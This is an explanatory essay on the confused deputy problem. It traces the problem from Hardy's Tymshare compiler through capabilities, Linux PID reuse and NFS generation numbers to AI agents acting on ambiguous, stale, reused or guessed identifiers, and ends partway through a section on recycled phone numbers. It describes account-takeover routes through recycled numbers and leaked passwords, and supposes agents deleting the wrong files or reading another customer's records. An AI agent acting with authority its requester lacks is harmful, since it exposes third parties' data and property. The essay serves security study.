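# Agents acting on ambiguous identifiers as a confused deputy risk

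## The compiler that overwrote a billing file

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request whose sender had no right to the result. Security researchers have known about the problem for decades, because many programs act for other people and hold more permission than any one of those people does. AI agents, which send email, issue refunds and delete files on someone's instructions, have made it pressing again. An agent uses a name, a number or an ID to work out which customer or file an instruction is about. If that identifier leads to the wrong one, the agent may still have valid permission to act on it.

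The term goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a three-page article about something that had happened some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with only inessential details changed.)

Tymshare's customers could run a FORTRAN compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, from a directory named SYSX. A user started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. At first this was safe because the compiler ran with the user's own permissions and could write only where the user could.

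But the company also wanted statistics on which language features people used. The programmers hard-coded the compiler to record them in a file named (SYSX)STAT. The compiler now needed to write in SYSX no matter who ran it, so they gave it a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own home directory.

That directory also held (SYSX)BILL, the billing information. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a home files license, the operating system opened the file. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

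Every permission was in order. The user had permission to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, identifies the decisive check as whether the compiler could write the billing file, which it could. The user did not have permission to write that file, but the operating system never checked.

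Hardy finds it hard to say where the mistake was. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output there. A rule against writing to SYSX would have blocked users with proper access who might want output there, and the name SYSX did not exist yet when the programmers wrote the output code. A special rule for (SYSX)BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files. Hardy concludes that the output code was correct at first and became wrong when Tymshare added the license. To notice that, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

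To repair this, Tymshare added a system call for switching what Hardy calls hats. Before opening a file, the compiler could now state whether it was relying on the license or on the user's permissions, and a request to open (SYSX)BILL under the user's permissions would correctly fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and permissions covered more than files. The rules for opening a file had already been growing too complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen ANDs and ORs.

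### Names, things and permissions

The string (SYSX)BILL is an *identifier*, a name, number, address or ID used to pick out a person, account or resource. The file it picked out at that moment is its *referent*. *Resolution* means finding the referent from the identifier. At Tymshare, the operating system did this when it opened the file, using a *binding*, which is a recorded link between an identifier and a referent (and sometimes a permission too).

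Much of this vocabulary is older than Hardy's article. Saltzer's *Naming and Binding of Objects* (1978) covers it at length for operating systems. His *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations* (1993) applies it to networks and attributes part of the field's confusion to a shortage of well-defined concepts. A file directory is a collection of bindings. According to Oracle's *Federated Naming Service Programming Guide*, such a collection lets people look up names and may also let them add and remove names, so the same name can refer to different things at different times.

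A name can also resolve to something unexpected on the day itself. Karp (2026) passes on the example of the path /data/../etc/passwd in *String processing errors*, a thread on a mailing list about capability security. The path begins with /data, so a program that checks only the text may treat the file as being in that directory. But the two dots mean "go up one level", so the operating system opens /etc/passwd, a file of user accounts.

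At Tymshare, (SYSX)BILL was a full and exact name that fitted only one file, and the operating system opened that file. The problem was that nothing linked the name to the permission. The name came from the user and the permission came from the license, and the system combined them without recording that they belonged to different parties. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that this is the general pattern: when the name of a resource and the permission to use it travel separately through a system, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies.

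Miller and colleagues also supplied the standard term for the kind of permission the compiler had. *Ambient authority* is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door simply opens if it deems the person worthy. The compiler's request to open a file contained a file name and nothing about which permission the compiler meant to use, so the operating system let the request through on the license. For the debugging output, the compiler's *principal*, meaning the person or program on whose behalf it acted, was the user. For the statistics it was Tymshare. The compiler had no means of keeping the two apart. (Hardy's preferred cure was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both picks out a thing and grants permission to act on it.)

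### The definition in symbols

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, writes a permission as a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and writes Priv(X) for the set of permissions that X holds. There is a confused deputy when, for some user U, deputy D and permission (o, r):

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the permission;
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
- U sends D a request;
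- as a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

At Tymshare U is the customer, D is the compiler, o is "write" and r is (SYSX)BILL. All four conditions hold.

These conditions also hold for the statistics file, even though the system was working as intended there. An ordinary customer could not write to (SYSX)STAT, the compiler could, and the customer's request caused the compiler to do it. Gallo therefore adds two conditions later in the paper. The request must designate the target, and the requester must lack the right to *cause* the action, which is different from lacking the right to perform it directly. The billing file still counts as a confused deputy case, but the statistics file does not, because its name came from the compiler's own code. A payment service that moves money through a bank when a customer pays a bill doesn't count either, because the customer is entitled to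 cause the payment despite having no direct access to the banking system.

Gallo acknowledges a gap in this repair. Someone has to decide whether each action belongs to the request or is the deputy's own housekeeping, and a program under bad influence could misclassify an action the request caused. The compiler's actions were easy to classify because its one housekeeping file had a fixed name. Classification is harder for a program that plans its own intermediate steps. If someone asks it to free up disk space and it deletes a backup, it is unclear whether the deletion is part of the request. Gallo leaves this classification to later work on enforcement.

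*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) states the core idea more briefly, saying that authority and causality diverge when a program uses a privilege from outside the request's authority merely because it has that privilege. Neither this wording nor Gallo's four conditions mentions an attacker.

### An agent in the compiler's position

An AI *agent* is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A *tool call* is a request from the agent to another program, made of an action and its arguments. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant asked to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The agent calls search_recipes with the argument "healthy vegetarian dinner", gets a list back and asks the user to choose. It then checks the pantry and orders whatever is missing, calling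 add_to_cart with the argument "tofu", for example.

The model only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured call. A host program then executes the call and returns the result, which may influence what the model does next. The paper stresses that the model's choice of a call is not an authorization decision. Some other part of the system has to decide whether the call may go ahead.

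The tofu example is harmless, but the argument could instead be a customer number and the action a refund. The company that deploys the agent, its operator, commonly gives the agent its own credentials so that it can serve any user. Each credential has a *scope*, the set of resources and actions it permits, and scopes tend to be vague about targets. Surapani and colleagues mention email.send, a scope in the style of OAuth, the web's common standard for delegated access. It lets the holder send mail but doesn't specify the recipient or the task. The recipient therefore comes entirely from the argument, much as the output file at Tymshare came entirely from what the user typed.

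Gallo lists identifiers that now take the file name's place: a document ID, a role identifier, a request target and a tenant ID. (A *tenant* is one customer whose data shares a system with other customers' data.) A support agent might be able to read every tenant's records. If a customer types in another customer's number, the database receives a valid credential and a number that exists, and returns the record. Siu and colleagues give an office example in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access because it needs it for administrative work, and if it runs the query, it is a confused deputy in the same sense as the compiler.

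*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and counts every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy. That seems right as long as "potential" is taken literally. The danger comes from permissions that the agent has and the requester lacks. An agent without these extra permissions can still do a great deal of damage, but it can't give anyone authority they didn't already have. The paper proposes removing the extra permissions by limiting the agent to those that everyone in the chain shares.

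The surplus can also grow without anyone changing the agent's code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. As with the home files license, instructions that were safe under the old permissions are unsafe under the new ones.

In one respect the agent is worse off than the compiler. The compiler took a name from the user and passed it on unaltered. An agent often composes the name itself, out of the user's words, earlier results and whatever else it has read. Surapani and colleagues note that this decision depends on the prompt and is probabilistic, so the same request need not yield the same target twice. (Outside text can steer it too, which is one reason why David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable".)

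Karp and Matt Rice disagreed in the mailing-list thread about how much this matters. Karp held that there is a vulnerability if someone other than the deputy designates the resource, and no problem if the deputy does. Rice replied that a deputy that designates the resource is still one logic error away from confusion. Karp's argument is stronger for the original compiler, because the name (SYSX)STAT was part of the code and came out the same on every run. Neither was arguing about agents in particular (Karp expressly disclaimed that), but Rice's worry looks more important for a program that works out its targets afresh each time.

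### Four ways an identifier misleads

An agent that chooses its own arguments can choose badly with nobody trying to mislead it. The identifier can let it down in any of these ways:

- It fits several things. An agent with instructions to email Anna finds two Annas in the address book and writes to the wrong one.
- It has a new holder. A phone company gives a cancelled number to a new customer, and an agent texts the previous customer's appointment details there.
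- The record is out of date. An agent's inventory lists a server as unused, though a team moved a live service onto it yesterday.
- The agent guessed. Someone asks for the removal of "the old draft", and the agent settles on draft-2, which nobody had mentioned.

A *reused identifier* is one that a holder has released and someone else has since received, like the phone number. A *stale identifier* is an identifier or record whose referent has changed since somebody stored or checked it. The two overlap, since an address book that still lists the number under its old holder is also stale. Both terms are useful because the errors can be prevented in different places. A phone company can wait longer before it reissues a number, but it can't update a stranger's address book, and in the server case nobody reissued anything.

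A *guessed identifier* is one that the agent inferred and its principal never supplied or confirmed. It is hard to catch because the tool call contains the same text, such as "draft-2", whether the user typed it or the agent inferred it. Telling the two apart requires *provenance*, a record of where a value came from.

In all four examples the permission check can pass, because the agent is allowed to send email, send texts, shut down servers and delete drafts. The check establishes that the credential covers the referent, but not that the person had that referent in mind. Better permission systems don't entirely remove the problem. Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, wrote in Karp's thread that almost any problem an attacker can cause through ambient authority can also arise from changes in what a name is bound to. If a directory entry changes while a program is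 following a path, the program may end up somewhere else, and Shapiro adds that capability-based systems have this hazard too.

### Accidents, attacks and the strict sense

Most retellings of the Tymshare story treat the user as an attacker. The Purdue lecture slides *Capability-Based Systems* describe "a malicious user". *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) says the caller tricks the compiler, and its formal account represents the adversary as a gap in the program where hostile commands can be inserted. Hardy's own account mentions only "some user" who came to know the billing file's name. Hardy later writes of a "crime" but gives no motive, and the user may have been curious or careless.

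Whether the overwrite was deliberate or accidental made no difference to the billing records, and Gallo's conditions give the same result either way, but the distinction matters for preventing a repeat. An attacker will look for the one name that does harm and keep trying, so a defence that nearly always works may offer little protection. The risk from accidents depends on how often an agent picks the wrong target and how bad the result is, so checking with the user or delaying deletion can help a lot. Surapani and colleagues put the "careless or malicious user" into a single entry of their threat model, which is reasonable when the user asks for something beyond their authority but omits the user who makes a proper request and whose agent acts on the wrong object.

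That user is not facing a confused deputy in Hardy's strict sense. Suppose a woman has two folders of photographs and asks her agent to delete the duplicates, but it deletes the originals. She had every right to delete either folder, so Gallo's first condition, that the user lacks the permission, is false, and there may be only one source of authority. All the conditions hold when a customer types in someone else's number and gets that person's records. Some of the agent incidents of 2026 are confused deputies in the strict sense, while others share only the gap between naming a thing and having permission to act on it.

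The distinction matters because the two cases need different fixes. Checking whether the user could write to (SYSX)BILL would have saved Tymshare's billing information, but the same kind of check wouldn't help the woman with the photographs, because she would pass it.

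## Capabilities: references that carry their own permission

The Tymshare user supplied a file name, and the compiler supplied the permission. A capability combines name and permission in one unforgeable reference, so a user can't pass the compiler a file without having some right to use it.

Suppose the compiler had used capabilities. The operators give it one for writing the statistics file. When a customer wants debugging output, the customer's command interpreter opens the output file with the customer's permissions and passes the open file to the compiler. If the customer picks (SYSX)BILL, the interpreter can't open it, so the compiler never receives anything it could use to overwrite the billing records. The compiler also doesn't need the home files license, because it no longer opens files by name.

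Using capabilities need not change what the user sees or does. Habitat Chronicles' introductory essay *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) uses Microsoft Word as an example. When someone picks a document from a menu, the operating system gives Word the file's path as text. Word passes the path back to have the file opened, but it could pass back any other path instead. If the operating system gave Word the open file, Word would have access to only that document.

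### File descriptors

Unix already supports both styles. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two commands that copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

With the first command, the shell (the Unix command interpreter) passes two pieces of text to the program cp. Since cp has to open the files itself, it needs permission for every file the user might name. With the second, the symbols < and > make the shell open both files and pass the program cat two *file descriptors*, which are small numbers standing for open files.

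A descriptor only has meaning inside one process, or running program, so descriptor 3 can refer to different files in different processes. According to the University of Texas lecture slides, this makes descriptors unforgeable, because a process can't reach a new file by guessing a number. It has to inherit the descriptor from the process that started it or receive it from another process. The slides' fix for the compiler is a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler under an agreed number, such as 3.

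This protects the user only as far as the program relies on what it was given. Miller and Shapiro point out that cat still runs with all the user's authority and could open other files by name, though it doesn't need to. They want to remove the first style, since the second already works.

### A process ID that changes hands

Descriptors also help when an identifier comes to refer to something else. Linux gives every process a number, its process ID (PID). Corbet (2019) explains in *Rethinking race-free process signaling* that most systems had a maximum PID of 32,768. After reaching the maximum, Linux starts over and reuses numbers that have become free, which can happen quickly on a busy machine.

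Suppose an administrator's script is meant to stop a stuck backup job:

1. The script looks up the job and finds that its PID is 4242.
2. The job finishes on its own, and Linux frees the number.
3. A database server starts, and Linux gives it PID 4242.
4. The script sends a termination signal to 4242, and the database stops.

The permission check passes because the administrator is allowed to stop either process. The number stopped referring to the backup job after the lookup, and the script could not detect the change.

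A *pidfd* is a file descriptor that refers to a process. If the script had held one for the backup job, its signal would have failed with the error ESRCH, even though another process now has the job's old number. The Linux manual page *pidfd_send_signal(2)* (2026) defines ESRCH as meaning that the target process does not exist. systemd, which starts and supervises services on many Linux systems, tracks processes through pidfds, according to the abstract for Linux Plumbers Conference's *PID FDs* (2024).

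The script still has to get the right descriptor. If it looks up a PID and then asks for a pidfd, the number can be reassigned to another process between the two steps. Corbet reports that the kernel developers saw only one completely safe method, which is to create the descriptor along with the process. Linux now has an option for this. A script that must start from a number can take the descriptor first, use it to check that the process is this backup job, and only then send the signal. If the script checked first, the number could still be reassigned before it took the descriptor.

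A pidfd fixes which process the caller is referring to, but Linux still checks the caller's permission in the usual way, so a pidfd is not quite a capability. The manual page lists a separate error for a caller that has a valid pidfd but lacks permission to signal the process. In the comments under Corbet's article, a reader, jkowalski, proposed attaching the permission to the descriptor too. Another, luto, objected that this fits Unix poorly, because a process can gain privileges by running a different program.

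Attackers have exploited the reuse of PIDs. When a program crashes, Linux can start a helper that saves the program's memory for debugging. Oracle explains in a blog post on a 2025 flaw that systemd's helper used the PID to look up who should have access to the saved memory. An attacker could replace a crashed privileged process with an ordinary one that had the same PID. The helper would inspect the ordinary process and then let the attacker read the privileged one's memory. The helper was a confused deputy in the strict sense, because it had a right to the memory and the attacker did not.

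Debian's *CVE-2025-4598* page notes that a comprehensive fix required the kernel to pass the helper a pidfd. Kernel developers merged that change for Linux 6.16, according to the mailing-list message *Please consider backporting coredump %F patch to stable kernels*.

Identifying a process by its PID and start time had already caused several vulnerabilities, according to bluca (2025) in *Process ids again*, a comment on the news site LWN. The recorded start time is too coarse, and attackers can arrange for both values to match.

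### Never reusing a number, or counting its uses

A more general remedy is never to reuse an identifier. Shepherd (2024), in *pidfs*, describes 64-bit process identifiers that Linux does not reuse until the machine restarts. 32-bit systems have too little room for this, so their identifiers can still be reused. A reader of Corbet's article calculated that a machine creating a process every microsecond would take about 290,000 years to use up the positive 64-bit numbers.

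Withholding numbers from reuse only works if there are plenty of them. Another reader asked why Linux couldn't avoid reusing a PID while anyone held a pidfd for it. The reply was that, with a limit of 1,024 descriptors per process, 32 processes could reserve every PID available by default.

Where numbers have to be reused, the system can add a *generation number*, a count of how many times it has reassigned each one. The Network File System (NFS), which lets computers use files stored on a server, does this. The server identifies a file partly by its inode number, which it may give to another file after a deletion. A client's reference, called a file handle, therefore includes both an inode number i and a generation number g. If G(i) is the server's current generation for that inode, the handle is valid only when

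g = G(i).

Suppose a file has inode 57 and generation number 3. Someone deletes it, and the server gives inode 57 to a new file with generation number 4. A client that still has the handle (57, 3) gets a "stale file handle" error, as *Case study of the Network File System (NFS)* (2006) explains. Without the generation number, the client would have read or overwritten the new file. A passage from the original NFS paper, reproduced in Porter's lecture slides *NFS*, requires the server to raise the generation number every time it frees an inode.

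The counter can also run out. A commit message for the Linux kernel's *pidfs* code describes an identifier that combined a 32-bit number with a 32-bit count of how often those numbers had wrapped around. Its author had overlooked an unlikely attack that could make the combination overflow.

Both remedies replace a wrong action with an error, which is a large improvement when the action is a deletion. But they only detect that an identifier has been reassigned. If an agent chooses the wrong Anna from an address book, neither remedy will catch the mistake if her entry is up to date.

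### Why access lists are different

Most operating systems use *access control lists*, which record who may do what with each resource. Capabilities differ from these lists in more than how they arrange the information, although a table can make the two look equivalent. If the table has a row for every user or program and a column for every resource, an access control list is one column and a program's set of capabilities is one row.

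Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. Their main objection is that the references point in opposite directions. An access list is stored with the file and refers to users, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, such as a path. A capability is held by the program and refers to the file, so it can both identify the file and authorize access to it. They also object that the table is only a snapshot, since two systems can start with identical tables but have different rules about who may change them.

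They distinguish the designs by seven properties, lettered A to G. The table gives their ratings for ordinary Unix file permissions, Unix file descriptors, and *object capabilities*, the pure form in which every reference to an object is a capability.

| Property | What it asks | File permissions | File descriptors | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | Does picking out a resource always convey the authority to use it? | No | Yes | Yes |
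| B. Dynamic subject creation | Can a program create new holders of authority? | No | Yes | Yes |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Is the power to edit permissions grouped by holder? | No | Yes | Yes |
| D. No ambient authority | Must a program select the authority it uses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Composability of authorities | Can a resource also be a holder of authority? | No | Yes, as pipes | Yes |
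| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | Must one holder have access to another before passing it authority? | No | Yes, through an access list | Yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | Can programs create new resources? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Property A matters most for the compiler. Access list systems cannot have it because they separate names from permissions by design. Property A also implies property D, because every request has to identify a resource, and if identifying a resource always conveys authority, every request selects the authority it uses. Miller and colleagues consider confused deputies hopeless to avoid without property D and easiest to avoid with property A.

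The remaining differences are less fundamental. Rajani and colleagues point out that an access list system could in theory have the other properties, even if existing systems don't.

### Taking a capability back, and keeping it in

Miller and colleagues think capabilities can be withdrawn and kept from spreading, contrary to two common objections.

Alice can withdraw access she has given by using a method that dates from 1974. Suppose she wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. (In this literature the names stand for programs.) Alice creates two linked objects, F and R. She gives F to Bob and keeps R. Bob's messages go to F, which passes them through R to Carol. To end Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol. Bob still has F, but it no longer does anything for him or for anyone he gave it to. The method depends on property E, since F has to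 be both something Bob can use and something that uses Carol.

The objection about spreading goes back to a 1984 argument by Boebert. Suppose Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance, and the rules forbid Bob from writing to low-level files, where secrets could leak. Alice has a capability to write to a low-level file, and she stores a copy of the capability in that file. When Bob reads the copy, he gains the ability to write secrets to the file.

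The reply is that Boebert assumed programs could store capabilities anywhere they could store data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so Bob can read the file's text without obtaining any capability stored in it. Under Property F, Alice can also pass a capability to Bob only if she already has access to him, so no capability can reach Bob unless a chain of references leads to him.

Boebert's argument does hold for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits that anyone can copy. Many access tokens that agents use today are such strings, so we can't assume that the 2003 reply covers them.

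### Attacks through the value

Rajani and colleagues showed that even well-protected capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They began by defining what it means for a program to be free of them. Take a deputy's program with a gap for an adversary's commands, and a set of storage locations the adversary would like to change. For any commands the adversary chooses, and for each location r in the set, at least one of these must hold when the program finishes:

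- *No adversary control.* Any other commands would have left the same value in r.
- *Direct adversary write.* The adversary could have put that value in r with their own permissions.

The original compiler fails to protect the billing file. The customer can't write to the file directly, but its contents depend on the program the customer submits. Capabilities prevent this attack because the customer can't obtain a reference to the billing file to pass to the compiler.

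A deputy might copy the contents of location s into location r, where the adversary may write to s but not to r. r ends up with 42 if the adversary puts 42 in s, and with 41 if the adversary puts 41 there. Both conditions fail, even though the adversary never named r or handed over a capability for it. The deputy already had that capability and used it on the intended location, but the adversary chose the value. The paper compares this to an attack in which a web server passes hostile text to a trusted database.

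Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent all such attacks under certain restrictions. Roughly, the deputy's code and initial memory must not contain a capability to write to any location that the adversary wants to change but can't write to directly. A deputy is useful largely because it can do things its users can't, and they concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

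Their definition would also rule out a compiler that bills customers by the length of their programs, since customers influence the bill. They therefore let programmers exempt such code by marking it as *endorsed*. They proved that tracking every influence on a value prevents all the attacks without the restrictions, though it also stops some harmless programs.

It is debatable whether the copying example is a confused deputy. Under Gallo's fuller conditions, the request has to designate the target, and here it didn't. But that distinction is harder to draw when the copied value is itself an identifier. Suppose an agent is allowed to update a company's address book and copies in a phone number from a stranger's email. The agent has changed the right entry, but the next confidential message to that contact will go to the stranger.

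### The right token for the wrong request

Gallo raises a different objection, about what happens after a program receives a token or capability. Suppose a support agent is serving two customers and holds a token for each one's records. While answering the first customer, it uses the second customer's token. The token is genuine and the agent is its proper holder, so the database returns the second customer's records.

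Gallo describes each use of a permission as a triple (o, r, ℓ), where o is the operation, r is the resource and ℓ is the *lineage*, the chain of steps that led to the use. A check based on possession ignores ℓ, so it must give the same result for (o, r, ℓ) and (o, r, ℓ′), even if one use is for the second customer's request and the other is for the first's. Tying the token to a cryptographic key doesn't help, because that establishes who is using the token but not which request they are using it for.

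Gallo's proposal, *Proof-of-Continuity*, makes the request carry a set of permissions C₀ from the start. Each later step must come with evidence that the previous step caused it, and its permissions must satisfy

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ.

If C₀ contains only permission to read the first customer's records, no later step in that chain can validly read the second's. The agent may still hold both tokens, but it can't combine them.

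Gallo accepts that capabilities already prevent the original compiler case, where the reference arrives with the request and the program uses it at once. The problem arises when a program keeps a capability and later uses it for something else. Miller and colleagues had warned in 2003 that a program must keep track of the purpose of each authority, as if labelling every key on receipt. Gallo wants the authorization system to enforce the link between each capability and its purpose, instead of relying on the program to maintain it.

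That seems a real improvement for agents. The safety proof is fairly easy, since it follows almost immediately from the rule that permissions can only shrink. Producing trustworthy evidence that one step caused another is harder, and Gallo leaves that to other work. The model also covers only a single sequence of steps, while an agent may make several calls at once and combine the results.

Continuity also doesn't settle what the user meant. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old draft" and C₀ includes permission to delete any of the user's drafts, a wrong guess is still a valid continuation of the request. To prevent that, C₀ would have to name the exact draft, so something would have to identify it before the chain begins.

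### Two valid capabilities

A compiler might hold descriptor 3 for the customer's debugging output and descriptor 4 for the statistics. If a programmer mixes up the numbers, the compiler writes debugging output over the statistics. Both descriptors are valid, and the compiler is entitled to use each. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee that a deputy will never be confused. They warn in particular against a program that tries every capability it has until one works.

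The woman with two folders of photographs has the same problem. If her agent holds a capability to delete from each folder, it can still delete the originals. Since reading and deleting are separate capabilities, she could give the agent read access to both folders and delete access only to the duplicates. But someone would first have to decide which folder held the duplicates, and that was part of what she had asked the agent to do.

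## Recycled phone numbers

Phone companies reassign numbers because they would otherwise run out. US numbers have ten digits, and NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators, cites a projection that the supply will last until about 2060 and a 1999 estimate that expanding it would cost society $50 billion to $150 billion. People give up numbers when they move abroad, stop paying or want to escape someone. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) puts US disconnections at about 35 million a year. American Banker's *Old phone numbers are ticking time bombs for customers' accounts* reports that more than 47 million numbers changed hands in 2023, though some of those changes came from businesses opening and closing thousands of lines at once.

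The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, requires them to hold a disconnected residential number for at least 45 days and at most 90 before reassigning it. Both limits still applied in April 2026, when the FCC's *Telephone Number Portability* (2026) waived only the maximum in disaster areas, so that displaced customers could get their old numbers back. The 45-day minimum comes from the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019), which allows 31 days for carriers' reports to reach a national database and adds a two-week buffer. The calculation doesn't include the time people need to update their accounts.

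UK practice varies by company. Which?'s *Phone number recycling investigation* found that giffgaff waits a year and Three at least 18 months.

### How the new holder gets the old account

The Which? investigation began with a forgotten Facebook password. The reporter typed in a mobile number to reset it, and two profiles appeared, the reporter's own and a stranger's. The stranger had held the number before and had never removed it from Facebook. If the reporter had picked her profile, Facebook would have texted the reset code to the reporter's phone. (The reporter messaged her a warning instead.)

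The carrier's record linked the number to a subscriber, and Facebook's linked it to an account. Only the carrier updated its record. A texted code shows that someone holds the number today, but the website treats the code as proof that this person registered the number.

A website that lets the new holder of a recycled number reset the previous holder's password comes close to being a confused deputy in the strict sense. The new holder has no right to the account, but the website has the power to open it and does so on request. However, a check against the website's own rule would find nothing wrong, because the rule lets anyone who receives the code reset the password. The rule is mistaken because it refers to a number when it should refer to a person.

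Many websites also text a code as a second check after the password, which helps against a stolen password. But if the same website accepts a texted code for resetting the password, someone who has only the number can get in. Lee and Narayanan call such websites "doubly insecure".

Some services still give access to an account with a texted code and no password. *Garmin Messenger is placing too much trust in SMS verification* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a user who installed the messaging app on a second phone, entered a texted code and saw old conversations reappear, without needing an account password. Conversations in the app can include travel plans and shared locations. The user controlled both phones, so the test didn't show a stranger gaining access through a recycled number. Garmin had not confirmed a flaw or a fix.

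### The Princeton study

In 2020, Lee and Narayanan, at Princeton, measured how often this opening existed. They opened prepaid accounts at Verizon and T-Mobile and used the web pages where customers change their number. The pages showed available numbers in full, so the researchers could record them without taking any. They left out AT&T, which had no such page. They logged 8,603 numbers at Verizon, from randomly selected six-digit prefixes, and 6,928 at T-Mobile, which showed at most 25 numbers per area code.

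Some of these numbers had never been assigned to anyone. New blocks tend to contain consecutive available numbers, so the researchers classed a prefix as likely recycled if no two available numbers in it were within 10 of each other. They found 159 likely recycled numbers at Verizon and 1,438 at T-Mobile. They used all 159 from Verizon and a random 100 from T-Mobile, for a total of 259.

They tested the rule on two people-search services, which compile personal details about a number's past and present owners. A number that has never had a holder shouldn't appear there. Of the 259 likely recycled numbers, 171 appeared, compared with 97 in an equally large sample from the other prefixes. So the rule selects for recycled numbers, but it misses many.

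The researchers then entered the 259 numbers into the account recovery pages of Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo. At least one website had an account on file for 171 of the numbers (the same total by coincidence). They abandoned each recovery at that point.

They also found 100 numbers that were linked to such an account and, through the people-search services, to an email address in a known password breach. An attacker could buy the leaked password and log in with it and the code texted to the recycled number, without resetting the password. But the researchers checked only that a breach had occurred, so some of those passwords may no longer have worked.

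The 171 accounts amount to 66% of the sample, but that rate can't be applied to all numbers on offer, because the researchers deliberately chose the numbers an attacker would choose. They also didn't know how many of the accounts allowed recovery by text, so they couldn't tell what share of takeovers would have succeeded. They were confident about 68 numbers, whose accounts were at Yahoo or AOL, where users had no safer setting. On the other hand, they tried only six websites, and people have accounts on many more. The study is good evidence that recycled numbers commonly left accounts exposed to takeover, but it didn't measure how often anyone took advantage of this.

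### A week with someone else's number

The second experiment is more relevant to agents that send messages. Between November 2020 and January 2021, Lee and Narayanan obtained 200 recycled numbers, 20 at a time, and monitored each for a week. The numbers received 1,491 calls and texts. To protect the previous holders, the researchers recorded only the time, the sender's number and whether it was a call or a text, then used the sender to judge which calls and texts were likely to be sensitive.

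Nineteen numbers received something sensitive that was meant for the previous holder. Six got messages from senders of login codes. Fourteen got calls or texts likely to contain personal information, from senders such as pharmacies, hospitals, schools and banks. (One number got both.)

The figure of nearly 10% in one week is probably too low for these 200 numbers, because it would not have included a revealing text from a friend's ordinary phone. It may be too high for recycled numbers in general, because the researchers chose only numbers still linked to an account at one of the six websites. No attack was needed, since the senders were mostly organisations using the number they had on file.

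### What has changed since

Neither carrier had published its recycling policy, so the researchers phoned customer service 13 times at each and asked how long it waits before reassigning a number. They got seven different answers from T-Mobile, ranging from an hour to a year, and eight from Verizon. After they shared their findings, both carriers added the 45-day minimum to their support pages in December 2020, with a reminder to update linked accounts. T-Mobile also revised its staff manuals. Verizon had already changed its prepaid system in November so that nobody could list every available number.

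Following those reminders takes a lot of work, and the Which? survey of more than 15,000 members suggests that many customers don't manage it. One in ten respondents had changed their mobile number in the past decade. Of those, only half had updated it everywhere relevant, and one in ten had updated it nowhere. A third of all respondents didn't know that companies reassign numbers. Which? members aren't a random sample of the public, and the survey didn't test whether anyone could get into the neglected accounts, so it doesn't show whether the Princeton figures have risen or fallen.

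### The Reassigned Numbers Database

Senders in the United States can also check whether a number may have been reassigned by using the FCC's Reassigned Numbers Database, which opened on November 1, 2021, with about 153 million numbers. Carriers must report permanent disconnections on the 15th of each month. The database holds only the date of each number's latest permanent disconnection, and no names.

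A sender submits a number n and a date d on which it was reasonably sure of reaching the right person, such as the day they last spoke. Let D(n) be the disconnection date on record. Under the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Supplements Guidelines* (2021), the answer is:

- "yes" if D(n) ≥ d, meaning that the number has been through a disconnection since then;
- "no" if D(n) < d, or if the number isn't in the database and d is January 27, 2021 or later;
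- "no data" if the number isn't in the database and d is earlier than that, because some carriers weren't yet required to keep records.

The cut-off was originally October 15, 2021. The FCC moved it back after early users complained of too many "no data" answers.

Carriers have to take part in the database, but senders can choose whether to use it and must pay for their queries. The FCC's *RND Launch* (2021) suggests pharmacies, shops, banks, debt collectors and doctors as users. The early users it presents are compliance and marketing-data firms that check numbers for clients such as energy companies. Using the database can protect senders from liability under the US law on unwanted calls if they had the intended recipient's consent, checked the latest version and were wrongly told that the number hadn't been reassigned.

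The FCC's Reassigned Numbers Database is less well suited to websites that text login codes, because its users must certify that they are checking numbers solely to make lawful calls or send lawful texts. Lee and Narayanan suggested in their conference slides that the FCC give such websites special access, because each query has a significant cost.

### An agent texts Maria

Suppose a US clinic has an agent that sends messages to patients.

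- **March 3, 2025.** Maria gives the clinic her mobile number, and the clinic saves it with the date.
- **January 20, 2026.** She cancels her phone service and forgets to tell the clinic.
- **February 15.** Her carrier reports the disconnection to the database.
- **March 6.** The 45-day minimum ends.
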